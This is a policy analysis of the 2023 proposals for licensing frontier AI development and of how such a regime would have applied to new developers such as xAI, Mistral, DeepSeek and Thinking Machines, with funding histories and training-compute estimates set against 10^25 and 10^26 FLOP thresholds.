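# Which frontier AI entrants of 2023 to 2025 a licensing regime would have stopped

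## What was the licence for frontier AI proposed in 2023?

A frontier AI licence is government permission that a developer would need before training or releasing one of the most capable AI models of its time. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the United States Senate to consider one in May 2023. A group of researchers published a fuller design in July, and two senators made a licence the first item of a legislative framework in September. Congress passed no such law, and a federal permit for work on advanced AI was still only a bill in November 2026, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. By May 2025 Altman had reversed his position. He told senators that prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", though he also said that "some policy is good", as Tech Brew reported in *Sam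 Altman changes his tune in the Senate*.

Between 2023 and 2025, new developers set out to build models that could rival those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They included Elon Musk's xAI, the French company Mistral, the Chinese company DeepSeek, and two firms started by former OpenAI leaders, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. Whether a licence would have kept any of them out depends first on what it would have required and which developers would have needed one.

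### Models, compute and permission

A language model such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. To train it, a developer feeds it text, has it predict the next word or fragment of a word, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. Because the text covers most of what people write about, the trained model can handle many kinds of task. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The most common figure in licensing proposals is 10^26 FLOP. A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, while ten thousand such chips working together would take about 116 days.

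A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so the label keeps moving to newer systems. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, defined the term more narrowly as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale, such as helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon. The definition uses "could" because nobody can reliably predict which model will have such an ability. The paper therefore advised regulators to assume that the next generation might, and to look at first among the models that took the most compute to train. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, when the finished model's abilities are still hard to predict.

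Under a licence, a developer needs approval before it can go ahead with a frontier model. Under a registration rule, it only has to tell the authorities what it is doing. Under a regime of penalties, it can also go ahead without approval, but if it breaks the safety rules, a supervisory authority can investigate, publish its offences, fine it or, in bad cases, bar it from the market. Anderljung and colleagues point out that airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks already need licences. A licence shifts the burden of proof, because an authority has to find a breach before it can impose a fine, whereas an applicant for a licence has to show in advance that it complies. The applicant also loses time while officials decide. Licensing and enforcement powers can be combined, since a regulator that grants licences can usually revoke them.

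### The three proposals of 2023

In his written statement for a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements for development and release" of models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". This wording allowed for registration alone, which would have stopped nobody. At the hearing, he specifically proposed licensing. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*, from Fox News, quotes him telling Senator John Kennedy that his first step would be to set up a federal body to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to withdraw the licence later. The official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, records a similar exchange with Senator Lindsey Graham, who remarked that people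 cannot simply decide to build a nuclear power plant. Altman agreed with him that an agency should be able to issue AI developers a licence and withdraw it.

A developer would have to show that its own staff and outsiders had tested the model before release, and publish the results. Altman wanted a wide range of experts to write the standards and keep them up to date. He did not give a number for the capability threshold. In its summary of the hearing, the law firm Pillsbury mentions one possible measure: whether a program could help someone create novel biological agents. An agency could only run a test like that on a finished model, so it could not use the result to decide whether to license a training run that has not begun. A development licence with a capability threshold would therefore need either a forecast of the model's capabilities or a substitute measure such as compute.

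The other witnesses disagreed about whether AI needed a new agency. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, supported Graham's proposal for one and suggested a body like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that would require developers to argue that a system's benefits outweigh its harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself, and thought existing regulators could apply them. When Graham pressed her on whether developers should need a licence, she agreed that they potentially should for some tools.

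Anderljung and colleagues gave the idea most of its structure two months later. Their central distinction is between a deployment licence, which a developer needs before it releases a model widely, and a development licence, which it needs before it trains one. A deployment licence is the more familiar kind: a drug company may experiment, but it may not sell the drug until the drug has gone through proper testing. The developer of a frontier model would have to meet four standards:

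- assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and for how reliably it does what its users and developer intend;
- let outside experts examine it;
- follow a fixed protocol that links the risks it finds to the form of release, from unrestricted use down to no release at all;
- keep watching after release, and repeat the assessment if new information comes in.

The main reason to regulate training as well as release was that someone could steal or leak a model before its developer released it. Weights had recently proved hard to contain. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week other people had posted the weights on several websites. Developers also use models internally and test them on small groups long before a public launch, and some models may never have one. A development licence might therefore require adequate security against theft,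 a register of risks and safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. The paper acknowledged that approval at this stage is less common in other industries, but it gave two examples. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate to test them, and American laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, follow handling rules and submit to inspections.

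The paper had 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Readers might fairly be suspicious of this, because incumbents, the companies already building frontier models in early 2023, stood to gain from any licence that kept rivals out. The authors themselves warned that regulation can add to incumbents' power and said its designers should actively work against this. They also wanted the government to help smaller applicants with the cost. They named no agency to run the scheme. They quoted a stricter view from Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, who had told senators that the government should be able to stop developers from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. Matheny's rule would have most affected developers who publish open weights, meaning they put a model's numbers online for anyone to download and run.

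They thought it was too early to require a licence. In their view, licensing was warranted "only" for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggested possible large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. They warned that requiring licences for the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They recommended that governments develop standards and collect information in the meantime.

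Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democrat and the Republican who led the subcommittee, proposed a licence in a text dated 7 September 2023. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, archived by AGORA (2023), would cover companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)". GPT-4 had by then been on sale for half a year. The framework would also cover models of any size for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. An independent oversight body would grant the licences, audit applicants and follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. To qualify, developers would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting.

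These conditions concern the company more than the model. A developer that kept up the four programmes would seem to qualify, and the senators named no test result that a model would have to achieve. They did not say whether a company needed its licence before training or only before release, or how much weaker than GPT-4 a model could be and still be covered. They also used "register" and "license" almost interchangeably. A bill would have had to settle all of this. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of the year. As it stands, the framework has the widest reach of the three proposals and probably the lightest requirements.

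### What an application would have involved

None of these texts specifies what a founder would have had to submit in a licence application. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) comes much closer. It adapts the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) process for certifying a new type of aircraft, phase by phase, to the way developers build frontier models. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would run the scheme.

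Under Salvador's proposal, a developer has to go through certification if it plans to use more than 10^26 FLOP for a model. Salvador took this threshold from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and no model had reached it at the time. The regulator could also require certification for a model that fell just short of the threshold, or for a smaller one with an unusual feature, such as a new architecture. Certification has five phases, separated by "gates" where the regulator has to accept a document or approve a step before the developer can continue.

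| Phase | What happens | What the gate requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The developer plans the model and consults the regulator informally | A report of the compute it intends to use |
| Before Training | The developer applies for permission to train, and a board of officials and independent experts checks the application | A Training Authorization |
| Training | The developer trains under inspection while the two sides agree on safety requirements and tests | The finished model, the list of requirements and the test plan |
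| Compliance Showing and Finding | The developer runs the tests and argues its case, and the regulator verifies both | A deployment card stating the permitted uses, with instructions for continued safety |
| Post-Deployment | Repeat testing, incident reports and inspections | No further gate, but the regulator can fine the developer or suspend or revoke the certificate |

In 2023, the Training Authorization would have been called a development licence and the deployment card a deployment licence. Salvador thought a government might start by requiring approval before release, and later require it before training too, once models had become more tempting to steal.

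A new company's plans would depend on its Training Authorization Application, which has five parts. First, the developer describes the model in full, including its architecture, its training data and where it will be deployed. Second, it gives a timeline with the number of operations for each stage of training. Third, it predicts how well the model will perform at successive checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), with a tolerance range for each prediction. Fourth, it sets out safety measures for the training run, with a margin in case the model turns out more capable than expected. Fifth, it shows that its data centres, and anywhere else it will keep the model, are secure enough against theft.

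The predictions determine how much safety and security the developer has to pay for. A developer that guesses too high buys protection it does not need. If it guesses too low, the regulator may demand more protection halfway through the run, or stop it. Salvador gives the example of stopping a model that already equals the best in the world a third of the way through training and looks set to improve a great deal more.

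An established developer would find this part easier because it can base its predictions on its own earlier models. The board would also decide how closely to involve itself based partly on the applicant's maturity and experience with the process. A company training its first large model has no such record, but it could use published scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it. Salvador would also accept wide tolerance ranges for especially novel models. A newcomer could therefore pass this part, though probably with closer involvement from the board.

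During training, the regulator and the developer draw up the Certification Basis, the list of requirements the finished model must satisfy. The FAA's requirements for aircraft are so exact that, for instance, a two-engine airliner 400 feet above the takeoff surface must have an available climb gradient of at least 1.2 per cent. Nobody had a comparable list for AI in 2024, and Salvador did not try to write one. He asked for requirements that a test can demonstrate, but accepted that early versions might have to rely on broader principles. Applicants would then have to wait for an official's opinion on whether they complied, which they could check themselves if the requirement were a number.

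The regulator then tests the model. It gets full access and repeats a sample of the developer's experiments, ideally without announcing which ones. Testers should also try to draw out the worst behaviour that users could produce if the model were released as planned. A developer that wanted to publish open weights would therefore face harder tests, since anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model and may strip out its safeguards. If the model falls short, the developer can offer more evidence, alter the model and repeat a large share of the tests, or ask for permission to release it in a more limited way. The regulator can refuse outright at every gate, but under this design conditional approval or a long wait seems more likely.

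### The licence at issue, and what it could do to an entrant

Here, "licence" means a standards-based licence that the government grants to any applicant that meets published safety and security standards, with no limit on how many may hold one. This is the natural reading of the 2023 proposals, because all three tied permission to a developer's conduct. A quota, like those many cities have set for taxis, would be a different policy with different effects. The licence has the two parts that Anderljung and colleagues described, one for training above a compute threshold and one for wide release. It also uses their standards, and Salvador's process is the guide to how an application would run. Who needs a licence depends heavily on where the compute threshold is set.

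In asking what a licence would have done to companies that started between 2023 and 2025, we assume that the law was already in force. This is stricter than Anderljung and colleagues advised, since they thought a licensing law was premature at that point.

For an entrant, meaning a developer founded in those years that set out to build frontier models, there are five possible outcomes:

- Not covered: its models fall below the threshold, or the law does not reach it, and it has nothing to apply for.
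- Covered and licensed: it needs a licence and gets one without much change to its plans.
- Delayed: it gets a licence, but trains or releases its model noticeably later than it did in fact.
- Deterred: it never applies, because its founders or investors think the cost, the wait or the uncertainty too great. A company that deliberately keeps its models under the threshold to escape the rule belongs here too.
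- Refused: it applies and the regulator turns it down, or later revokes the licence for good.

Only deterrence and refusal stop an entrant outright, although a delay could also stop a company that ran out of money while it waited. The effect on a company can also change over time, because a developer may release small models for a year or two before it attempts one above the threshold. Deterrence is the hardest of the five to judge because, unlike a refusal, a company that nobody founded leaves no record. Any claim that a licence would have deterred entrants therefore has to rest on comparing the money and time a licence would have required with what the real entrants had.

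## Who entered between 2023 and 2025, and with what money?

Most of the entrants had raised hundreds of millions of dollars before they trained a large model. Investors valued two of them, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, at more than $10 billion before either had released a model. The founders came mostly from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and nearly all the companies trained on Nvidia chips.

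| Developer | Founded | Where the founders had worked | Money raised, by date | Chips | First notable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | March 2023, United States | Tesla, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Google, Microsoft | $135 million by December 2023; $6 billion in May 2024; $6 billion in December 2024 | Nvidia, in its own data centre from July 2024 | Grok-1, November 2023 |
| Mistral | April 2023, France | Google DeepMind, Meta | €105 million in June 2023; €385 million in December 2023; about €600 million in June 2024; €1.7 billion in September 2025 | Nvidia, at first rented | Mistral 7B, September 2023 |
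| DeepSeek | July 2023, China | High-Flyer, a hedge fund | Nothing from outside until June 2026, then about $7.4 billion; nearly $16 billion in October 2026 | Nvidia, at first High-Flyer's | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024, United States and Israel | OpenAI, Apple | $1 billion in September 2024; $2 billion in April 2025; a reported $5 billion in July 2026 | Google's own chips, then Nvidia | None by August 2026 |
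| Thinking Machines | February 2025, United States | OpenAI | $2 billion in July 2025; an Nvidia investment in March 2026 | Nvidia | Its first, July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | March 2023, China | Recurrent AI, Google, Meta | More than $1 billion in February 2024 | Nvidia | The model behind the Kimi chatbot, October 2023 |
| Reflection AI | 2024, United States | Google DeepMind | $130 million by March 2025; $2 billion in October 2025 | Undisclosed | No frontier model by October 2025 |

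For a development licence, the money a company held just before its first large training run matters most. Companies seldom announce the date of that run, so the nearest public sign is usually a model's release or the opening of a data centre. Mistral had raised about €490 million when it released its first large commercial model, Mistral Large, in February 2024. xAI had raised more than $6 billion when it switched on its data centre in Memphis that July, and Thinking Machines had raised at least $2 billion when it released its model in July 2026. Safe Superintelligence has disclosed no large run, and DeepSeek had no outside investors when it trained the models that made it well known.

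### xAI and the $24 billion valuation

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, incorporated xAI in March 2023 and announced it in July. That December, the company told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had sold about $135 million of a planned $1 billion in shares. Fox Business' *Elon Musk's xAI gets $6B in new funding and announces valuation* reports that a $6 billion round five months later valued xAI at $24 billion. The investors included Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, Fidelity and Prince Alwaleed bin Talal of Saudi Arabia.

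In *Certified Safe*, Salvador uses xAI's $24 billion valuation to show how much money a new frontier developer could attract, but wrongly says that xAI reached it "before its first product launch". *xAI Raises $6 Billion At $24 Billion Valuation* (Chowdhry, 2024) quotes the company's own statement, which dates the release of Grok-1 on Musk's social network X to November 2023. Paying subscribers to X could use it from December. The error probably comes from xAI's announcement of the round, which promised to spend the money on taking its "first products to market" but also listed Grok-1, Grok-1.5 and Grok-1.5V as already launched, according to PYMNTS's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Raises $6 Billion to Accelerate R&D*. Salvador's broader point holds up, but Safe Superintelligence would have been a better example.

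Much of the money went on chips. *Certified Safe* puts the price of an H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, at about $30,000. At that price, the 100,000 H100s in the first phase of the Memphis data centre would have cost $3 billion, half the May round, not counting buildings, electricity or staff. xAI raised another $6 billion in December 2024.

By late 2026 xAI belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which was renting computing power to xAI's competitors. *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Anthropic pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power and Google about $800 million, and that either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. AI brought in $7.6 billion of SpaceX's $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter. Musk reportedly told staff that the company was falling behind in AI,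 and in August he renamed an internal engineering chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". He has also sidelined Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). The Information reported in *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* that SpaceX also talked to Microsoft over the summer about leasing capacity.

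Musk's remarks to staff are second-hand, but the rental business supports them, since a company would have little reason to rent so many chips to rivals if its own models could earn more from them. xAI had overcome the shortage of money and chips that stops most newcomers, but it still did not keep up with the leaders.

### Mistral, and why DeepSeek had no venture rounds

Mistral entered with far less money. Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind, and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta, to start it in Paris in April 2023. By June, with no product, they had raised €105 million from a group led by the venture firm Lightspeed. In September they published the weights of Mistral 7B, a small model, and thanked the cloud company CoreWeave and the operators of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, for help with computing. In December they raised another €385 million in a round led by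 Andreessen Horowitz.

Microsoft began selling Mistral Large through its cloud service in February 2024 and invested €15 million in Mistral, far less than it had invested in OpenAI. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, led a €1.7 billion round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. This was less than half of Safe Superintelligence's valuation five months earlier, although Mistral had customers and had released several models.

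DeepSeek took no venture capital for its first three years because its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, could fund it. Liang Wenfeng, who had co-founded High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou as an offshoot of the fund. High-Flyer uses machine learning to choose its trades and already needed large computers for that work. In 2021 it began building a cluster that cost about 1 billion yuan (then about $150 million), and it had collected roughly 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before American export controls cut off the supply. It could lend DeepSeek those machines and pay the researchers from its earnings. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2023 that venture investors wanted a way to get their money out, which did not suit long-term research. A year later he said that his problem was access to advanced chips and had never been money.

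High-Flyer, a private firm, has not published what it spent on DeepSeek, so its spending cannot be compared with xAI's funding rounds. The well-known figure of about $5.6 million covers only one successful training run of DeepSeek-V3, the model released in December 2024. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the run's chip-hours by a rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek states in its technical report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes the cost of buying a cluster and employing staff.

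DeepSeek has since started to raise outside money, like the others. Its first outside round closed in June 2026 and brought in more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion. Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*, reports a valuation of more than $50 billion, which made it the most valuable AI start-up in China. Liang provided a controlling share of the money himself, and the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were the top backers, according to Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. Leading the round also let him keep control of the company, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. A second round of nearly $16 billion followed in October, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors included some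 of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. A hedge fund's earnings were enough to get DeepSeek close to the frontier in 2024, but its raising $23 billion in about four months suggests that it needed more to stay there.

### Two companies from OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple. According to *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company raised $1 billion in September 2024, when it had ten employees, at a valuation of about $5 billion. In April 2025 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion, in a round led by the investment firm Greenoaks and joined by Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It probably raised more outside these two rounds, since the data firm PitchBook, as cited in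 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), puts its total before the summer of 2026 at $7 billion, about $4 billion more than the two rounds combined.

Safe Superintelligence relied mainly on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, until July 2026, when Nvidia bought a substantial stake in the company. Press reports put the investment at $5 billion. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that Safe Superintelligence says the deal will let it increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. The company still had no product, but a month later Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggested that one might be close.

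Thinking Machines raised its first $2 billion even faster. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced the company in February 2025, and in July Andreessen Horowitz led a seed round that valued it at $12 billion. A seed round, the first that a start-up raises, more often brings in a few million dollars. In October 2025 the company launched its first product, Tinker, a service for adapting open-weight models from other developers. It released the first model of its own in July 2026, four months after Nvidia agreed to invest, and IT之家 reports that it trained the model on Nvidia hardware.

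*英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes these two deals as part of Nvidia's strategy of tying leading labs to its chips by offering money and computing power together. Google's investment in Safe Superintelligence, alongside a large supply of TPUs, looks much the same. A founder who wanted to train at the largest scale therefore already had to convince one of a handful of suppliers, who could refuse for any reason and had no published standard to apply.

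### Smaller entrants, and developers that fell back

In China, Moonshot AI shows the same link between chips and money. Yang Zhilin, who had worked on language models at Google and Meta during his doctorate, started the company in Beijing in March 2023. Its chatbot, Kimi, became popular because it could read very long documents. Alibaba, which runs China's largest cloud business, disclosed in its accounts that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36 per cent of Moonshot. In July 2025 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

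Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Reflection AI in 2024. The company started with tools for writing software and raised $130 million in its first year. In October 2025, Nvidia led a $2 billion round to fund an open-weight frontier model that Reflection had not yet trained.

Others gave up training frontier models. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, started 01.AI in Beijing in 2023, and investors valued it at more than $1 billion within eight months. The company released a well-regarded open-weight model, Yi-34B, in November 2023. By early 2025 it had stopped training very large models, and Lee said that only the biggest technology companies could afford to continue. 01.AI turned to building business products, partly on top of DeepSeek's models.

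Inflection is the best-known company to have retreated from frontier development. Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, both from DeepMind, and the investor Reid Hoffman founded it in 2022, so it is a comparison case rather than an entrant of 2023 to 2025. It raised $225 million that year and $1.3 billion in June 2023, from Microsoft, Nvidia, Bill Gates and others. It planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s, which would have cost $660 million at $30,000 each. Its chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users in March 2024, when Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff. Microsoft paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection then turned to business customers, and its new chief executive said later that year that it was no longer competing to build the next generation of models.

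Inflection's case does not clearly show that capital kept it out, because the company did not run out of money, Microsoft made its founders an attractive offer, and Pi earned little. Still, $1.5 billion had kept Inflection near the frontier for less than two years, and the next step was getting more expensive. In the summer of 2024, xAI opened a cluster more than four times as large as Inflection's. Adept, another company from 2022, cited fundraising directly when Amazon hired its founders that June, explaining that its original plan would have meant spending much of its attention on raising money for its models.

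Even these retreats understate how much capital restricted entry, because each of the companies had at least found investors to begin with.

### How many firms can the frontier support?

Salvador expected few entrants. *Certified Safe* cites estimates that one frontier model could cost $1 billion to train by 2027 and $10 billion by 2032, and concludes that an industry with many firms could not survive at that price. Jack Corrigan of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology feared that the market would become less competitive. His *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (2025) identifies four chokepoints through which large technology companies can favour or exclude newcomers: computing power, data, access to existing models, and product distribution. The entrants' history fits at least two of these, computing power and distribution. Google, Nvidia and Alibaba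 supplied chips and capital together. Musk could offer Grok to X's users immediately and Mistral sold through Microsoft, while Inflection had to find Pi's users itself.

Some scholars suspect that frontier AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve at lower cost than two. It seems to fit because a model is expensive to train but costs little to run for one more user. A second developer would have to pay the training cost again.

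Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject this conclusion in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, although they agree that only three firms, or perhaps four with xAI, work at the frontier. They compare the cost of training with the size of the market. OpenAI expected $13 billion of revenue in 2025. If it spent about $5 billion a year running its models, $8 billion would be left. If GPT-5 cost $1 billion to train, as some have speculated, a market of that size could pay for eight such training runs.

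The result depends on what counts as the fixed cost. A developer also pays for research, failed experiments and salaries. If staying at the frontier costs $4 billion a year instead of $1 billion, the same $8 billion supports only two firms. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies lose money, and attribute the losses to heavy spending on research and growth. A newcomer would have to match that spending but would start without OpenAI's 900 million users.

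Goldstein and Salib's case is stronger just behind the frontier. OpenAI put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million. Less than two years later, DeepSeek trained V3, a better model, for a little over $5 million. Part of the difference comes from technical progress. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Over the 21 months between the two releases, that would cut $100 million to about $16 million, so DeepSeek beat the trend by a factor of about three, if its figure and OpenAI's measure the same thing. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure excludes its research costs. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had research costs too, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek worked out.

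The other part comes from how performance grows with compute. Under the 2020 scaling law they cite, a model's prediction error falls roughly as the 0.05 power of training compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, bought at a fraction of the price, would then have an error only about 12 per cent higher. Small gaps in this error can go with large gaps in what a model can do, so the follower may be further behind in capability than in error.

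They also doubt that having many users gives the leaders a lasting advantage. Developers used to improve models mainly by adding human-written text, and a popular chatbot collects more of it. Since late 2024, progress has depended more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers. A new company can build such problems without any users.

These accounts are compatible if competing at the frontier differs from competing behind it. By 2025, a serious attempt at the frontier took billions of dollars and the backing of a chip supplier, and few founders could get either. Many more companies could train a good model six months or a year behind the best, and as such models became cheaper to train, they became less likely to cross a compute threshold.

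## Which entrants would have needed a licence, and when?

With the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, xAI would have needed a licence in 2024 to train Grok-3. Public estimates show no other entrant crossing that threshold by the middle of 2025. At 10^25 FLOP, Mistral would probably have needed a licence too, and Thinking Machines would have needed one in 2026. DeepSeek's V3 was well under both thresholds but was a better model than GPT-4, so a rule based on capability would have applied to it. Safe Superintelligence has never released a model, so perhaps only a rule based on a company's spending would apply to it.

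### How to estimate training compute

Most developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. The usual formula is C = 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, processed in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations.

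Meta's Llama 3.1 provides a check on the formula. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and six times the product is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's paper gives the same figure, according to *Compute-intensive models*, a database kept by the research group Epoch AI.

DeepSeek-V3 needs one adjustment. It has 671 billion parameters, but it uses a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only a small part of the network. About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, and only those count towards N. DeepSeek's technical report gives 14.8 trillion training tokens, so the sum is:

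6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek's training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is a third of 10^25 and about a thirtieth of 10^26. The cost of the run supports this figure. At DeepSeek's price of $2 per chip-hour, $5.6 million pays for 2.8 million chip-hours. To finish the run in that time, each chip would have had to average about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second, a third of its top speed at the precision most developers then used. Nvidia reached about 41 per cent of top speed when it trained one of its own large models, so DeepSeek's figures are plausible.

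### The entrants at 10^25 and 10^26

Epoch AI searched for every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It checked releases from companies with enough chips, the top of the main leaderboards and the most-downloaded open models. By mid-2025 it had found 33 such models and could not rule out another 22. In the table below, the figures for GPT-4, Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek-V2 are Epoch's. The other three figures come from putting the developers' numbers into the formula.

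| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, for comparison) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Chips and training time | Probably | No |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Training cost and a rental price | Too close to call | No |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens | No | No |
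| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely chips, growth since Mistral Large, test scores | Probably | No |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | xAI's comparisons with other models | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens | No | No |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Chips, training time and xAI's statements | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Parameters and tokens | No | No |
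| Inkling (Thinking Machines) | July 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Parameters and tokens | Narrowly | No |

Mistral Large is the least certain result. Epoch estimated its training compute by dividing the model's known training cost by the hourly price of chips at Scaleway, a French company that rents them out. If the estimate is a tenth too high, the model falls below 10^25. The estimate could easily be that far off if Mistral paid slightly more than Scaleway's rate, or if the cost included some failed runs. If Mistral got a discount, the true figure would be higher than the estimate.

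In its notes in *Compute-intensive models*, Epoch describes its estimate for Mistral Large 2 as a guess from sparse details. The formula helps somewhat, because the number of parameters is public. With 123 billion parameters, all of them active, the model passed 10^25 if Mistral trained it on more than about 13.6 trillion tokens. Leading models of the time seem to have used around 15 trillion, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025). So Mistral Large 2 probably passed 10^25, though by less than Epoch's figure suggests.

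Even GPT-4, which Senators Blumenthal and Hawley gave as their example, might have fallen below a threshold of 10^25. Epoch's 90 per cent range for it runs from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25.

Thinking Machines had little to license in its first year, when its only product was a service for adapting other developers' models. In May 2026 it showed a research preview of "interaction models", built for conversation without the usual pauses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines drops a new, highly responsive model designed for humanlike interactions* (2026). It released its first general-purpose model, Inkling, with open weights on 15 July 2026. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* gives 45 trillion training tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token,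 training took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

A regulator would know more than Epoch does, because under the process Salvador proposes in *Certified Safe*, a developer states its planned compute before training and inspectors follow the run. The uncertainty makes it hard to say now who would have been covered, but it would have been a smaller problem for the regulator.

Avoidance would have been a bigger problem. Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, who held workshops on defining frontier AI in the summer of 2023, expected developers to find creative ways of counting their compute if a strict rule depended on it. They compare this with people splitting large payments into smaller ones because American banks must report transactions above $10,000.

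A developer whose model was just over the threshold could have stayed under it with almost no loss of performance. Under the scaling law that Goldstein and Salib cite, in which error falls as the 0.05 power of compute, Mistral could have trained Mistral Large with a tenth less compute and its error would have been about half a per cent higher. To keep Grok-3 under 10^26, xAI would have had to use nearly four-fifths less compute. That would have raised the error by about 8 per cent, enough to matter for a company trying to catch OpenAI.

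### xAI would have applied in 2024

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3 as the first model in its data with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, but it would have needed a development licence before training started. If all 100,000 chips in the Memphis data centre were used at 40 per cent of their top speed, the estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations would have taken about 136 days. To meet the February release date, training would then have had to begin by the start of October 2024. It probably began some weeks earlier, since developers need time to refine and test a model after the main run.

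xAI would therefore have needed permission to train about a year and a half after Musk incorporated it. To have the permission in hand when the chips were ready, it would have had to apply by the summer of 2024, soon after its first $6 billion round. It would have needed a deployment licence the following February.

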